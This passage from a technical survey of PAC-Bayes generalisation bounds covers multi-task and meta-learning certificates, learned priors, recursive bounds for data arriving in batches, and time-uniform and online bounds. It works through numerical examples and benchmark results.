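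The improvement comes partly from shorter codes and partly from better fits. On split-CIFAR10, the convolutional network's training error was 0.30 in both cases, so the shorter code accounts for the whole improvement. With shuffled pixels, the training error also fell, from 0.234 to 0.101. If it had stayed at 0.234, the shorter code would have lowered the certificate from 0.612 to about 0.35, and the better fit accounts for the rest. With permuted labels, the code shrank by less than a quarter, but the training error fell from 0.194 to 0.066.

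The best of these certificates are still fairly loose. The kl bound also gives a lower limit, and for shuffled pixels it places the average risk between about 0.04 and 0.20. Ordinary, unrestricted networks trained separately were about 94 per cent accurate on this benchmark, judging by the 85 per cent target. The upper limit is therefore about three times their error rate, and it applies only to the average over the tasks.

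The split-CIFAR100 certificates are weak for two reasons. The convolutional network misclassifies 63 per cent of its training images, so no code could bring its certificate below that. The problem is hard with only 450 images per task, and even ordinary networks were right only about 44 per cent of the time. The vision transformer has a much lower training error, 27.4 per cent, but its joint code takes 16,469 bits. This adds 0.30 nats per training example, about nine times as much as in the MNIST example with shuffled pixels.

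### What pretraining contributes

The vision transformer started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, while the other networks started from random weights. Pretraining doesn't explain the drop from 0.660 to 0.280 on split-CIFAR10, because the transformer started from the same kind of pretrained weights in both cases.

Pretraining affects comparisons between the two kinds of network. On split-CIFAR10, the joint certificate was 0.527 for the convolutional network and 0.280 for the transformer. The transformer's bound includes no term for what it learned from ImageNet, whereas the convolutional network's code has to cover everything it learned. The architectures also differ, and the transformer had 30 tasks with about 1,250 images each, while the convolutional network had 100 tasks with about 450 each. So we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is due to pretraining.

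The certificate is valid only if the pretraining images are independent of the task images, so Lotfi and colleagues excluded ImageNet as a target in their transfer experiments.

### A new task with its own data

Suppose the learner has trained on the T tasks and then receives labelled examples for a new one. The matrix B is already fixed and was chosen without these examples, so it can be part of the prior, and its description adds nothing to the new task's bound.

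Ten directions may suit the earlier tasks but not the new one, so Zakerinia and colleagues add some random directions. The new network's weights are

θ = θ₀ + Bα + Aw,

where A is a fixed random matrix and only α and w need describing. The learner can also reuse the earlier codebook, and spends one bit to record whether it does. The single-task description-length bound then applies. With 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the standard-rate margin is 0.39 for a description of 855 bits and 0.13 for one of 100 bits.

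The table shows the average certificates over ten runs.

| Dataset and network | Without transfer | With transfer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 0.604 | 0.151 |
| MNIST, permuted labels | 0.581 | 0.497 |
| Folktables | 0.548 | 0.401 |
| Products | 0.261 | 0.161 |
| split-CIFAR10, convolutional | 0.871 | 0.580 |
| split-CIFAR10, vision transformer | 0.700 | 0.283 |
| split-CIFAR100, convolutional | 0.982 | 0.848 |
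| split-CIFAR100, vision transformer | 0.911 | 0.606 |

For the vision transformer, "without transfer" still means starting from ImageNet weights, so its two columns compare one kind of transfer with two.

This guarantee holds even if the new task is unrelated to the earlier ones, as long as the prior doesn't depend on the new task's examples, because a poor prior only loosens the bound. If the earlier tasks were misleading, the new network will need a longer description or make more training errors. A learner who is unsure whether the old directions will help can divide the prior weight equally between a code that uses them and one that doesn't, which adds one bit to the description.

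Independence is easy to violate when a benchmark reuses one collection of images. The MNIST tasks all use random subsets of the same dataset. If the new task's subset overlaps with an earlier one, B may depend on some of the new task's images, even if the pixels are arranged differently.

The small gain with permuted labels shows that tasks can be closely related in a way that the subspace code doesn't capture. Ten labels can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and specifying one order takes only 22 bits. Suppose the earlier tasks had produced a network with a training error of 0.066 on the new task once its outputs were correctly relabelled. With 2,000 examples, a code that listed the possible orders would then give a certificate of about 0.11, compared with 0.497 for the subspace code. Reordering the labels changes the network's last layer in a direction that the earlier tasks may not have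 needed, so the learner has to describe much of that change from scratch.

*Operator-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Multitask Deep Learning* (2026) instead derives a guarantee for a new task from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of predictors can fit random labels.

### Similar and dissimilar tasks

*Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues, 2024) tests how much such certificates depend on how similar the tasks are. Its first experiments used MNIST tasks with swapped pixels. There were ten earlier tasks of 60,000 images each, and the new tasks had 2,000 images each. With 200 swaps, five methods that learn a prior from the earlier tasks gave certificates between 0.11 and 0.24 for the new tasks, with test errors of about 0.02.

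But a single fixed network that ignored the new task's data had a lower certificate than the other methods, 0.092, even though its test error of 0.087 was about four times theirs. Its certificate was lower because the KL divergence is zero for a predictor that doesn't adapt, and the new examples serve as a test set. The tasks in this benchmark are evidently so alike that one network does reasonably well on all of them. The same is probably true of the shuffled-pixel tasks on which Zakerinia and colleagues got their best transfer result, although that experiment had only a tenth as much data from earlier tasks.

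For a harder test, Leblanc and colleagues made each task a choice between two MNIST digits. The new tasks all involved a 0 or a 1, which none of the training tasks did. A single fixed network could now do no better than guess. The methods with a learned prior had test errors of about 0.35, but their certificates were 0.68 or higher, above the 0.5 error rate of guessing. For one of these methods, the KL divergence between prior and posterior rose from about 160 nats on the tasks with 200 swapped pixels to about 660 nats on the digit pairs.

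Their own method did better here. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that takes a task's dataset as input and outputs the weights of a classifier for that task. In one version, the first half of the hypernetwork passes only one selected example and a 64-bit message to the second half. The second half was trained on the earlier tasks, so it adds nothing to the bound, however large it is. Selecting one example out of 2,000 and sending the message adds ln 2,000 + 64 ln 2, or 52 nats, to the bound's complexity term. The learner computes the bound on the other examples, since the selected one helped to determine the classifier. The bound was 0.28 on average, with a test error of 0.155.

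This approach also gave loose bounds on pairs of CIFAR-100 classes with at most 200 examples per new task, where no method had a certificate below 0.5. The lowest, 0.544, came from the fixed network that did not use the data. The best hypernetwork had 0.600, and the methods with a learned prior had 0.80 or higher. Several of these methods had test errors of about 0.3, so they had learned something about the new tasks, but their certificates were too loose to show it.

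## What can be promised about a task not yet seen?

The previous section's certificates for new tasks all used labelled examples from those tasks. Before any such examples exist, a guarantee can only be about the average over tasks that might come up. The table compares this guarantee with the two covered so far.

| What the guarantee covers | Data it needs | What it assumes about the tasks |
|---|---|---|
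| Average risk over the T tasks already seen | Examples from those tasks | Nothing about how they are related |
| Risk on one new task, with a prior inherited from earlier tasks | Examples from the new task | The prior doesn't depend on those examples |
| Expected risk on future tasks | Examples from the earlier tasks only | Earlier and future tasks are independent draws from one environment |

A company that trains spam filters would need the third guarantee to tell people who haven't signed up yet how well their filters will work.

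### The task environment

Data from old tasks can't support conclusions about a new one unless something connects the tasks. In 2000, Jonathan Baxter modelled this connection as a task environment, an unknown probability distribution over tasks. For each task, the environment produces a data distribution, which then produces m examples. The T observed tasks and all future tasks come from independent repetitions of this process.

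The company can't choose a filter for a future customer before seeing that customer's messages, but it can choose a learning procedure, a rule that takes m examples and returns a posterior. In most of the work below, everything about the procedure is fixed except the prior it starts from. The environment risk R_env of a procedure is the expected risk of the posterior it returns on a new task, where the expectation is over the draw of both the task and its m examples. A bound on R_env can be stated before the new task's data exist, but it applies to predictions made after the procedure has learned from m labelled examples of that task.

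R_env is also an average over tasks. If it is at most 0.1, up to a fifth of future tasks could still have an error rate of 50 per cent or more, by Markov's inequality.

### From examples to tasks, and from tasks to the environment

Let R̄ be the average risk of the posteriors on the T observed tasks and r̄ their average training error. Then

R_env − r̄ = (R_env − R̄) + (R̄ − r̄).

The second bracket is the gap that the multi-task bounds limit. To bound the first, we can treat each task as a single example. If we fix a prior before seeing any data and run the procedure with it on every task, the resulting T risks are independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with expected value R_env for that prior. This is the setting of McAllester's bound, with priors in place of predictors and tasks in place of examples. We can't observe the T risks, but the multi-task bound already limits their average.

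The learner gives each step half of δ. Let K₀ be the divergence of the hyper-posterior from the hyper-prior, and K the total cost from the multi-task bound, which is K₀ plus each posterior's expected divergence from the shared prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all hyper-posteriors at once,

R_env ≤ r̄ + √[ (K₀ + ln(4√T/δ)) / (2T) ] + √[ (K + ln(8M/δ) + 1) / (2M) ].

This follows from a more general theorem in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*. K₀ appears twice, and in the first square root it is divided by the number of tasks rather than the number of examples.

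That makes the first root large when there are few tasks. With 20 tasks and δ = 0.05, it is 0.38 even if K₀ is zero. (It would be 0.36 if this step could use all of δ.) In the earlier example with 20 tasks of 100 examples each, a hyper-posterior with a divergence of 100 nats gave a certificate of 0.21 for the average over the observed tasks. For future tasks, the first root is 1.63 with the same divergence, so the bound is vacuous.

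| Tasks | First root, K₀ = 0 | First root, K₀ = 100 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

More examples per task would not change any of these numbers. As with the multi-task bound, more tasks can't remove the uncertainty within each task, and in this example the second root never falls below about 0.16.

Some of the gap between results on observed tasks and what can be guaranteed for new ones is unavoidable. Suppose a procedure is always wrong on 14 per cent of the tasks in the environment and perfect on the rest. The chance that 20 random tasks include none of the bad ones is about 5 per cent. So even after 20 perfect results, no method can guarantee an environment risk much below 0.14 at 95 per cent confidence without further assumptions.

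### Learning a prior by minimising the bound

Pentina and Lampert proved the first PAC-Bayes bound of this kind. Because they fixed λ in both steps, K₀ enters their bound as K₀/√T rather than under a square root. With K₀ = 100 nats and T = 20 tasks, that term alone is about 22.

They used the bound as a training objective in two ways, both for linear predictors. One method learns a weight vector as the starting point for every new task, and penalises each task's weights for moving away from it. The other learns a low-dimensional subspace of the input features, so that each new task needs only a few weights. They tested the methods on land-mine detection in 29 regions, exam scores from 139 schools, and 49 image classification tasks, each distinguishing collies from one other animal. In each case they set some tasks aside to stand in for future tasks. With enough training tasks, the learned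 priors gave better predictions than learning each task alone, and results comparable to those of existing transfer methods.

Amit and Meir made the approach work for neural networks. Their prior has a mean and a variance for every weight, and gradient descent adjusts these together with a separate posterior for each training task. The hyper-posterior is a Gaussian centred on the prior's parameters, so training adds noise to the prior. Their bound has a square root at both levels, which greatly affects training. The table shows percentage test errors on new MNIST tasks with 2,000 examples each. The prior came from five tasks with permuted labels or ten tasks with 200 pixel swaps.

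| Method | Permuted labels | Swapped pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| Prior centred on the average of the trained networks | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Minimising Pentina and Lampert's bound | 82.8 | 74.9 |
| Minimising Amit and Meir's bound | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian objective | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| MAML | 1.2 | 3.8 |

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) learns initial weights that a few steps of gradient descent can adapt to a new task. The complexity terms in Pentina and Lampert's bound were so large that the networks trained with it as the objective learned almost nothing.

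When only the labels changed between tasks, the learned prior had low variance in the lower layers, which kept them nearly fixed, and high variance in the output layer, which left it free to change. When the pixels changed, the pattern reversed. But a prior learned from only one or two permuted-label tasks gave worse results than learning the new task from scratch.

None of these low error rates comes with a useful guarantee. With δ = 0.05, the task-level term in Amit and Meir's bound is 0.81 for five tasks and 0.58 for ten, before any divergence is added. The divergence would add a lot, because the prior has two parameters for every weight in the network. Their printed formula for this divergence includes the hyper-posterior's noise term once instead of once per parameter, so a bound calculated from it would be too low. The Bayesian objective did about as well, so the experiment is weak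 evidence that the method works because of the guarantee.

### The best hyper-posterior in closed form

Amit and Meir's method has to store a posterior for every training task and update all of them whenever the prior changes. Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *PACOH*, removed the need for this by using the Gibbs posterior as the learning procedure. For a prior P and task i, let

Z_i(P) = E_P[ e^(−βr_i(h)) ],

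where r_i is the training error on task i and β is a constant. As in the derivation of the Gibbs posterior, the smallest possible value of training error plus KL/β is −ln Z_i(P)/β. Substituting this into the bound eliminates the individual posteriors:

R_env ≤ average over tasks of E[ −ln Z_i(P)/β ] + (1/λ + 1/(Tβ)) K₀ + C,

where the expectation is over priors drawn from the hyper-posterior and C does not depend on the hyper-posterior. What remains is again an average plus a multiple of a divergence, so the best hyper-posterior is also a Gibbs distribution, this time over priors. It multiplies the hyper-prior's weight on P by

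exp( (λ/(Tβ + λ)) · [ln Z₁(P) + … + ln Z_T(P)] ).

For example, with 20 tasks of 100 examples each, λ = 20 and β = 100, the factor in front of the sum is 1/101. Two candidate priors start with equal weight, and −ln Z_i(P)/β is 0.1 on every task for the better prior and 0.3 for the other. The exponents are then −1.98 and −5.94, so the better prior gets 98 per cent of the weight. An ordinary Bayesian calculation has no such factor and would favour the better prior by e^400 to 1. The factor makes the 20 tasks count roughly as 20 observations instead of 2,000, which is appropriate for predicting new tasks.

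The algorithm approximates this distribution with a few candidate priors. Gradient descent moves them towards high values of the formula, while a repulsion term keeps them apart. The algorithm's memory use does not grow with the number of tasks.

In one experiment on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, each task was to distinguish five letters after seeing five examples of each. With 30 training tasks, the method classified 88.5 per cent of new examples correctly. A Bayesian network without transfer managed 79.5 per cent, Amit and Meir's method 70.0 and MAML 69.3, so the last two did worse than learning without transfer. On synthetic regression tasks, a similar method without a hyper-prior did much better on its training tasks than on new ones, especially with fewer than 100 training tasks. With the hyper-prior, this gap almost disappeared.

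The hyper-prior is therefore useful for preventing overfitting to the training tasks, even when the bound is too loose to certify anything. For losses between 0 and 1, C is

λ/(8T) + β/(8m) + ln(1/δ)/√T.

With 20 tasks and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.67. The theorem also covers unbounded losses, but it then requires assumptions about their tails both within tasks and across the environment. *Scalable PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning via the PAC-Optimal Hyper-Posterior* (Rothfuss, Josifoski and colleagues, 2022) extended the work and added a condition missing from the 2021 theorem, that λ is at least √T and β at least √m. Under that condition, C is at least 0.71 for 20 tasks with 100 examples each.

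### Fast rates in the number of tasks

The single-task bounds improve when training error is low, and the task-level bound can improve in the same way. If we knew that a procedure's average risk on the 20 observed tasks was zero, inverting the binary kl at the task level with K₀ = 0 would bound the environment risk by 0.25 instead of 0.38. If the average risk were 0.21, the bound would only fall from 0.593 to 0.585.

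Guan and Lu proved fast-rate bounds for this setting in 2022. *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (2022) covers many existing bounds with a single theorem. The theorem uses one function to compare training error with risk inside the tasks and another to compare the observed tasks with the environment. Different choices of these functions give the different bounds.

*Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* (2023), by Riou, Alquier and Chérief-Abdellatif, obtains a fast rate without requiring low error. It relies on Bernstein's condition, under which the variance of a predictor's excess loss, compared with the best predictor, is at most a constant times its mean. When this holds, the excess risk of a Gibbs posterior shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m. The condition can fail for ordinary predictors, but the paper shows that it always holds at the meta level, where the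 learner chooses a prior for Gibbs posteriors. The excess risk from having to learn the prior should therefore shrink like 1/T, where T is the number of tasks. With a hundred times as many tasks, it would fall by a factor of 100 rather than 10.

This result measures how far the learned prior falls short of the best one, on average over random tasks. The learner doesn't know how well the best prior would do, so the result explains why learning a prior can be efficient but doesn't guarantee a specific level of performance on a new task.

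### Learning the procedure itself

Many practical methods transfer something other than a prior, such as a set of features, a step-size rule for gradient descent, or a hypernetwork. *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* covers all of these by using distributions over learning procedures. The learner fixes one distribution in advance (the meta-prior) and chooses another after seeing the tasks (the meta-posterior). The candidates can be of completely different kinds, such as neural networks alongside decision trees.

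The divergence between these two distributions replaces K₀ in the bound's task-level term. The hyper-posterior over priors still appears, but only in the other square root, whose denominator is 2M. There it measures how similar the procedure's outputs are across tasks, although the procedure need not use a prior.

If the same posteriors for the 20 tasks had come from a procedure chosen before the tasks arrived, the 100 nats for the hyper-posterior would count only against the 2,000 examples, and the guarantee for future tasks would be about 0.21 + 0.38 = 0.59 instead of vacuous. If the learner had instead picked the procedure from a list of 1,000, the extra 6.9 nats would raise this to about 0.78. Any information the procedure takes from the old tasks still counts at the task level.

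In a numerical comparison, each task was to learn a linear classifier in two dimensions from five examples. The new bound was below 1 with ten tasks, while five earlier bounds were vacuous with fewer than 20 tasks.

The extra flexibility also led to a better method. In Amit and Meir's approach, the mean of the prior is both the starting point for training and the point towards which the penalty pulls the weights. The method in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* learns these two points separately. With ten training tasks of 600 images, this reduced the error on new permuted-label tasks with 100 images from 13.7 to 7.9 per cent. On tasks with shuffled pixels, where the two learned points were nearly the same, the error stayed at 9.9 per cent. Minimising Guan and Lu's fast-rate bound gave errors of 89.9 and 20.5 per cent on the same two benchmarks. An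 error of 89.9 per cent is no better than guessing among ten digits, so a bound with a better rate is not necessarily a better training objective.

Zakerinia and Lampert extended this framework in 2025 to tasks with different numbers of examples. They invert the kl twice, first to bound the average risk over the observed tasks using the training errors, and then to bound R_env using that result, with T as the sample size. When the risks are small, the gap shrinks like 1/m + 1/T. For example, if the first step bounds the average risk over 20 tasks by 0.02 and the meta-posterior equals the meta-prior, the second bounds R_env by 0.31, compared with 0.40 at the standard rate.

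They also define a version of the environment risk that gives more weight to tasks with more examples. It multiplies each task's risk by m/m_max, where m_max is the largest possible sample size, so the result is not an error rate. In the product data from their multi-task experiments, the average task has 2,450 examples and the largest has 22,530. In a similar environment, the weighted risk could not exceed about 0.11, and a value of 0.05 would mean that nearly half the predictions were wrong. Their experiments test only the multi-task bounds, so they don't show how tight the bounds on either version of the risk are for future tasks.

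### When new tasks have fewer examples

R_env describes future tasks whose sample sizes follow the same pattern as those of the observed tasks. But in practice, people often learn a prior from tasks with plenty of data because the new tasks will have little. Amit and Meir's training tasks had 60,000 images each and their new tasks had 2,000. In the experiments with separate starting points, the training tasks had 600 images each and the new tasks had 100. A bound calculated on the training tasks would apply to learning from 60,000 or 600 images, and the procedure's risk with fewer images could be much higher.

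Ding and colleagues worked on this mismatch in *Bridging the Gap Between Practice and PAC-Bayes Theory in Few-Shot Meta-Learning* (2021). According to Rothfuss and colleagues, the paper adapts the 2021 PACOH bound to cases where the training tasks have many more examples than the target task. This also let Ding and colleagues connect the theory to MAML and Reptile, two popular methods that learn initial weights.

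A learner with enough data per task can avoid the mismatch more directly. Suppose the new tasks will have 100 examples and each training task has 600. The learner runs the procedure on 100 examples from each training task and measures its error on the other 500. For a fixed procedure, the expected value of this error over random tasks is exactly the environment risk for 100 examples. McAllester's bound over the T tasks then gives

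R_env ≤ average measured error + √[ (KL + ln(2√T/δ)) / (2T) ],

where KL is the divergence of the meta-posterior from the meta-prior. There is no second root, because the measured errors are unbiased and no longer need a correction for training on the same examples. But for 20 tasks, the remaining root is still at least 0.36.

### Do future tasks come from the same environment?

In most of these experiments the assumption holds by design, because the experimenters generate tasks by random permutations or set aside a random part of a collection. Outside a benchmark, the best support for the assumption would be similar random sampling. If a company picks 200 of its customers at random and learns from their data, the guarantee applies to other customers picked at random from the same list. It doesn't automatically apply to next year's customers, who may differ from earlier ones.

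The independence assumption can also fail. If twenty hospitals belong to two chains, we may learn little more from them about hospitals in general than we would from two hospitals, but the formula would still use T = 20.

Rothfuss and colleagues deliberately went outside the assumption in their vaccine experiment. They wanted to find peptides, short chains of amino acids, that bind to a particular variant of an immune-system protein. They learned a prior from five variants and tested it on the one genetically least similar. The learned prior made the search substantially more efficient, but the theorem does not cover a task selected for being different.

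Suppose a share ε of future tasks comes from outside the original environment, and the procedure has environment risk R_env on the rest. Since no risk exceeds 1, the average risk over all future tasks is at most (1 − ε)R_env + ε. With R_env = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.28. The old tasks contain no information about ε, so its value has to come from knowledge of how the new tasks will arise. If every new task comes from a different environment, ε is 1 and the bound is 1, which is true of any procedure. Pentina and Lampert suggested relaxing the assumption that tasks are drawn independently from one environment, for example to cover tasks that get steadily harder. Guarantees for tasks that arrive in a drifting sequence need a different approach.

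Labelled examples from the new task remove the need for an environment. Holding out 100 of them for testing gives a plain test-set bound with a margin of 0.12 at δ = 0.05, about a third of what the task-level term adds for 20 earlier tasks. If there are too few examples to hold any out, the learner can use all of them with an inherited prior, as Zakerinia and colleagues did.

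## How can a prior be updated as data arrive without losing confidence?

A prior can come from earlier data on the same task as well as from earlier tasks. Suppose a company trains a spam filter for one customer and receives newly labelled messages every month, all from the same distribution. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior after one month becomes the prior for the next. This also gives valid PAC-Bayes bounds, because each month's prior doesn't depend on that month's messages. But the bound for the latest posterior divides by only the number of messages in the latest batch.

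Suppose each of the first nine batches has 1,000 messages, the ninth posterior equals its prior, and its training error is 0.02. At δ = 0.05 the Seeger–Maurer bound is 0.042. If the tenth batch has only 100 messages and nothing else changes, the bound rises to 0.11, although the company now has more data. Seldin calls this a leaky pipeline, because the bound counts only the messages in the latest batch, however many were used to train the prior. The company could instead keep its original prior and compute the bound on all 9,100 messages, but the KL divergence would then be between the original prior and the final posterior. If that divergence is 100 nats, the bound is 0.050.

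### Recursive PAC-Bayes

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, proposed a way to stop the leak. Let Q₁ be the posterior after the first batch and Q₂ the posterior after the second. Before the second batch arrives, the learner fixes a number γ between 0 and 1. The risk of Q₂ is then

R(Q₂) = [ R(Q₂) − γR(Q₁) ] + γR(Q₁).

The learner can use both batches to bound R(Q₁), because Q₁ is a posterior relative to the original prior P, and a posterior may depend on all the data but doesn't have to. So the learner averages the error of Q₁ over all the examples.

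The bracket is an excess risk. Q₁ doesn't depend on the second batch, so it can serve as the prior for a bound on the bracket that uses only that batch. To see how this works, draw one predictor from each posterior for every example. Call it a new error if only the predictor from Q₂ is wrong, and a corrected error if only the one from Q₁ is wrong. Then

R(Q₂) − γR(Q₁) = (1 − γ)R(Q₂) + γ( rate of new errors − rate of corrected errors ).

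Each of the three rates on the right is the frequency of a yes-or-no event, so the binary kl can bound each one separately. The bounds are tight when the posteriors mostly agree and new errors are rare.

With more batches, the learner repeats the same step. The bound for Q_t is the bound on its excess risk plus γ times the bound for the previous posterior. The bound on the excess risk at step t uses batch t and all later batches. The first steps usually have large KL divergences because the original prior is poor, but nearly all the data can be used to bound their excess risks, and repeated multiplication by γ shrinks their contribution to the final bound.

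### A two-batch example

Suppose a learner has 19,800 examples and then receives 200 more. Q₁ is 20 nats from P and has an error rate of 0.30 on all 20,000 examples. Q₂ is 2 nats from Q₁. Q₂ corrects Q₁'s errors on 3 per cent of the 200 new examples and makes no new errors, so its error rate on them is 0.27. Let γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05.

The bound on R(Q₁) is 0.325. For the excess, inverting the kl on the 200 new examples gives a risk of at most 0.423 for Q₂, a rate of new errors of at most 0.049 and a rate of corrected errors of at least 0.002. The excess is therefore at most

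0.1 × 0.423 + 0.9 × (0.049 − 0.002) = 0.085,

and the bound on R(Q₂) is 0.085 + 0.9 × 0.325 = 0.378. The ordinary bound, with Q₁ as the prior and only the 200 new examples, is 0.408. The recursion recovers some of the lost confidence, but Q₂ still has a worse certificate than Q₁, because 200 examples are too few to show that its corrections outnumber its new errors.

Collecting the terms shows where the recursive bound comes from. It equals

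(1 − γ) × (bound on R(Q₂) from the new batch) + γ × (bound on R(Q₁) + bound on the change).

The part multiplied by 1 − γ is the ordinary data-splitting bound with a slightly larger logarithmic term. So for fixed posteriors, the recursive bound is a weighted average of two bounds and is smallest when γ is 0 or 1. A learner who doesn't know which is better can compute both and divide δ between them.

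### Did the recursion tighten the bounds in practice?

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, each with 60,000 training images. They set γ = 1/2 throughout. The last batch always had half the images, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The table gives the results in per cent. "Excess loss" is an earlier method that bounds the excess over a single reference network trained on the first half of the data.

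| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion test error | Fashion bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prior, all data | 33.5 | 45.7 | 38.4 | 46.4 |
| Prior trained on half the data | 37.1 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.0 |
| The same, with excess loss | 15.1 | 19.2 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| Recursive, 2 batches | 13.9 | 32.1 | 26.6 | 40.4 |
| Recursive, 4 batches | 10.9 | 20.3 | 21.3 | 29.3 |
| Recursive, 8 batches | 9.7 | 15.8 | 19.2 | 24.2 |

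In the two-batch run on MNIST, the bound for Q₁ was 0.370 and the bound on the excess was 0.136. Adding half of the first bound to the second gives 0.185 + 0.136 = 0.321. With eight batches, the method had the lowest test error and the lowest bound on each dataset.

However, the recursive bound doesn't explain this improvement. The reported KL divergences and training errors let us estimate the ordinary bound for the same final posteriors, using the previous posterior as the prior and only the last 30,000 images. On MNIST this estimate is about 0.24 with two batches and 0.12 with eight, lower than the 0.321 and 0.158 from the recursion. The networks themselves improved, because several rounds of training let them move far from the random prior in small steps. The data-splitting baseline is also unusually weak, since Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used data splitting to certify an error of 2.8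 per cent on MNIST.

Little confidence is lost when the last batch contains half the data. The recursion should help more when a small batch follows a large one, but Wu and colleagues left externally fixed batches to future work. Their theorem covers batches of independent examples from one distribution, with the number of batches fixed in advance.

### When examples depend on earlier ones

Sometimes the examples are not independent. For instance, a company might choose which messages to label based on the mistakes its filter has made so far. *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues, 2011) shows that the usual bound can still hold under this kind of dependence.

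This kl bound requires only that each predictor h have an expected loss on the next example equal to a fixed number R(h), whatever has happened so far. The company can meet this condition by weighting the losses. If it labels a message with probability p, it counts the loss divided by p when it labels the message and zero when it doesn't. The expected value is p × loss/p, which equals the loss, so the choice of p doesn't bias the estimate. If p is never below 1/10, the weighted losses lie between 0 and 10, and the company divides them by 10 before applying the bound.

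The original proof used independence only to bound the expected value of e^(m·kl(r(h)|R(h))). Seldin and colleagues replace the last loss with an independent coin flip that has the same expected value given the past. The exponential is a convex function of the losses, so this can't lower its expected value. They then do the same for each earlier loss, back to the first. This leaves m independent flips of one coin, for which Maurer's limit of 2√m holds. The rest of the proof doesn't change.

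If the expected loss varies between examples, the differences between actual and expected losses still form a martingale, as in the token-level bounds for language models. Two further theorems cover this case, one with nearly the same form as Catoni's linear bound and the other much tighter when the differences have small variance. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) lists later extensions, including one to unbounded differences.

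These two theorems bound the average expected loss over the examples already seen. If spammers change tactics and a filter's risk rises from 0.1 on the first 900 messages to 0.5 on the last 100, the average is only 0.14. A bound on that average does not limit the risk on the next message without an assumption about how fast the distribution changes.

### Checking the bound after every example

All these bounds assume that the number of examples is fixed in advance. A company that recalculates its bound after every message and stops once the bound falls below a target breaks this assumption. The bound can fail with probability up to δ at each sample size, and stopping this way makes the company more likely to pick a size at which it fails.

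In *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023) solve this by replacing Markov's inequality with Ville's. Suppose a gambler starts with £1, never goes into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games. By Markov's inequality, the chance of having £20 at a time chosen in advance is at most 1/20. Ville's inequality gives the same limit for the chance of ever having £20.

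For a predictor h, let the gambler's wealth be multiplied after each example by

e^( λ(R(h) − loss) − λ²/8 ).

By Hoeffding's inequality, the expected value of this factor is at most 1, so the game is never favourable. The same is true of the wealth averaged over the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, this average therefore stays below 1/δ forever, and the change-of-measure inequality gives, for all m and all Q at once,

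R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + ( KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) )/(λm) + λ/8.

This is Catoni's linear bound with λm in place of λ, and it holds at every sample size without an extra term. But a fixed λ is best for only one sample size. With a divergence of 20 nats and δ = 0.05, the best λ for 1,000 examples gives a margin of 0.59 at 100 examples and 0.059 at 10,000. The best λ for 10,000 examples would give a margin of 0.034 at that size.

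Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues' general method is a union bound over sample sizes. Giving size m a failure probability of 6δ/(π²m²) adds 14.3 nats at m = 1,000. In the running example with a training error of 0.02, this raises the certificate from 0.071 to 0.089. They also cite a 2023 result by Jang and colleagues that makes the Seeger–Maurer bound valid at every size by replacing 2√m with √(π(m + 1)). The new term is slightly smaller once m exceeds 3, so the company can check as often as it likes without loosening its usual certificate. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of the martingale approach is that it can handle dependent examples.

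These results let a learner stop at any time and change the posterior after every example. But they require the prior to stay fixed, so they don't show how to update it without losing confidence.

### Bounds on a sequence of posteriors

In online PAC-Bayes, the prior can change as well as the posterior. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) credits Haddouche and Guedj's 2022 work with bringing PAC-Bayes to online learning. For each example i, the learner chooses a prior P_i before the example arrives and a posterior Q_i afterwards. The obvious choice for P_i is the previous posterior, Q_{i-1}.

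The gambling argument carries over, with the wealth in round i averaged over P_i. For losses between 0 and 1, it gives

average of R(Q_i) ≤ average loss of Q_i on example i + [ sum of KL(Q_i||P_i) + ln(1/δ) ]/(λm) + λ/8.

Suppose each of 1,000 updates moves the posterior by 0.01 nats. The divergences add up to 10 nats, and with the best λ the margin is 0.081 at δ = 0.05. If the learner instead measures each posterior's loss on the next example before updating, the divergences drop out of the bound and the margin falls to 0.039. This equals the margin for a test set of 1,000 examples, because each posterior is tested on an example that was not used to form it.

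However, the guarantee covers the average over the whole sequence, and the company wants to know about its current filter. If the risk is 0.4 in the first half of the sequence and 0.1 in the second, the average is 0.25. Wu and colleagues make a similar objection to the online bounds that Haddouche and Guedj published in 2023. The confidence in those bounds comes from combining many posteriors rather than from evidence about any one of them, and keeping many posteriors takes a lot of computing resources.

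### From regret to generalisation

Online learning can also help prove bounds for ordinary data sets. Online algorithms are judged by their regret, the amount by which their total loss exceeds that of a fixed alternative chosen in hindsight. *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners* (2015) used a PAC-Bayes argument to show that small regret implies good generalisation. In *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, Lugosi and Neu (2023) made the connection exact by defining a game.

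In round i, a player chooses a distribution P_i over predictors and only then sees example i. The cost of a predictor h is c_i(h), its loss on that example minus its risk R(h). Each distribution's cost is the average over predictors drawn from it. Over m rounds, a posterior Q that the learner chose using all the data has a total cost of m(r(Q) − R(Q)). The player's regret against Q is the player's total cost minus this amount, so

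R(Q) − r(Q) = regret/m − (player's total cost)/m.

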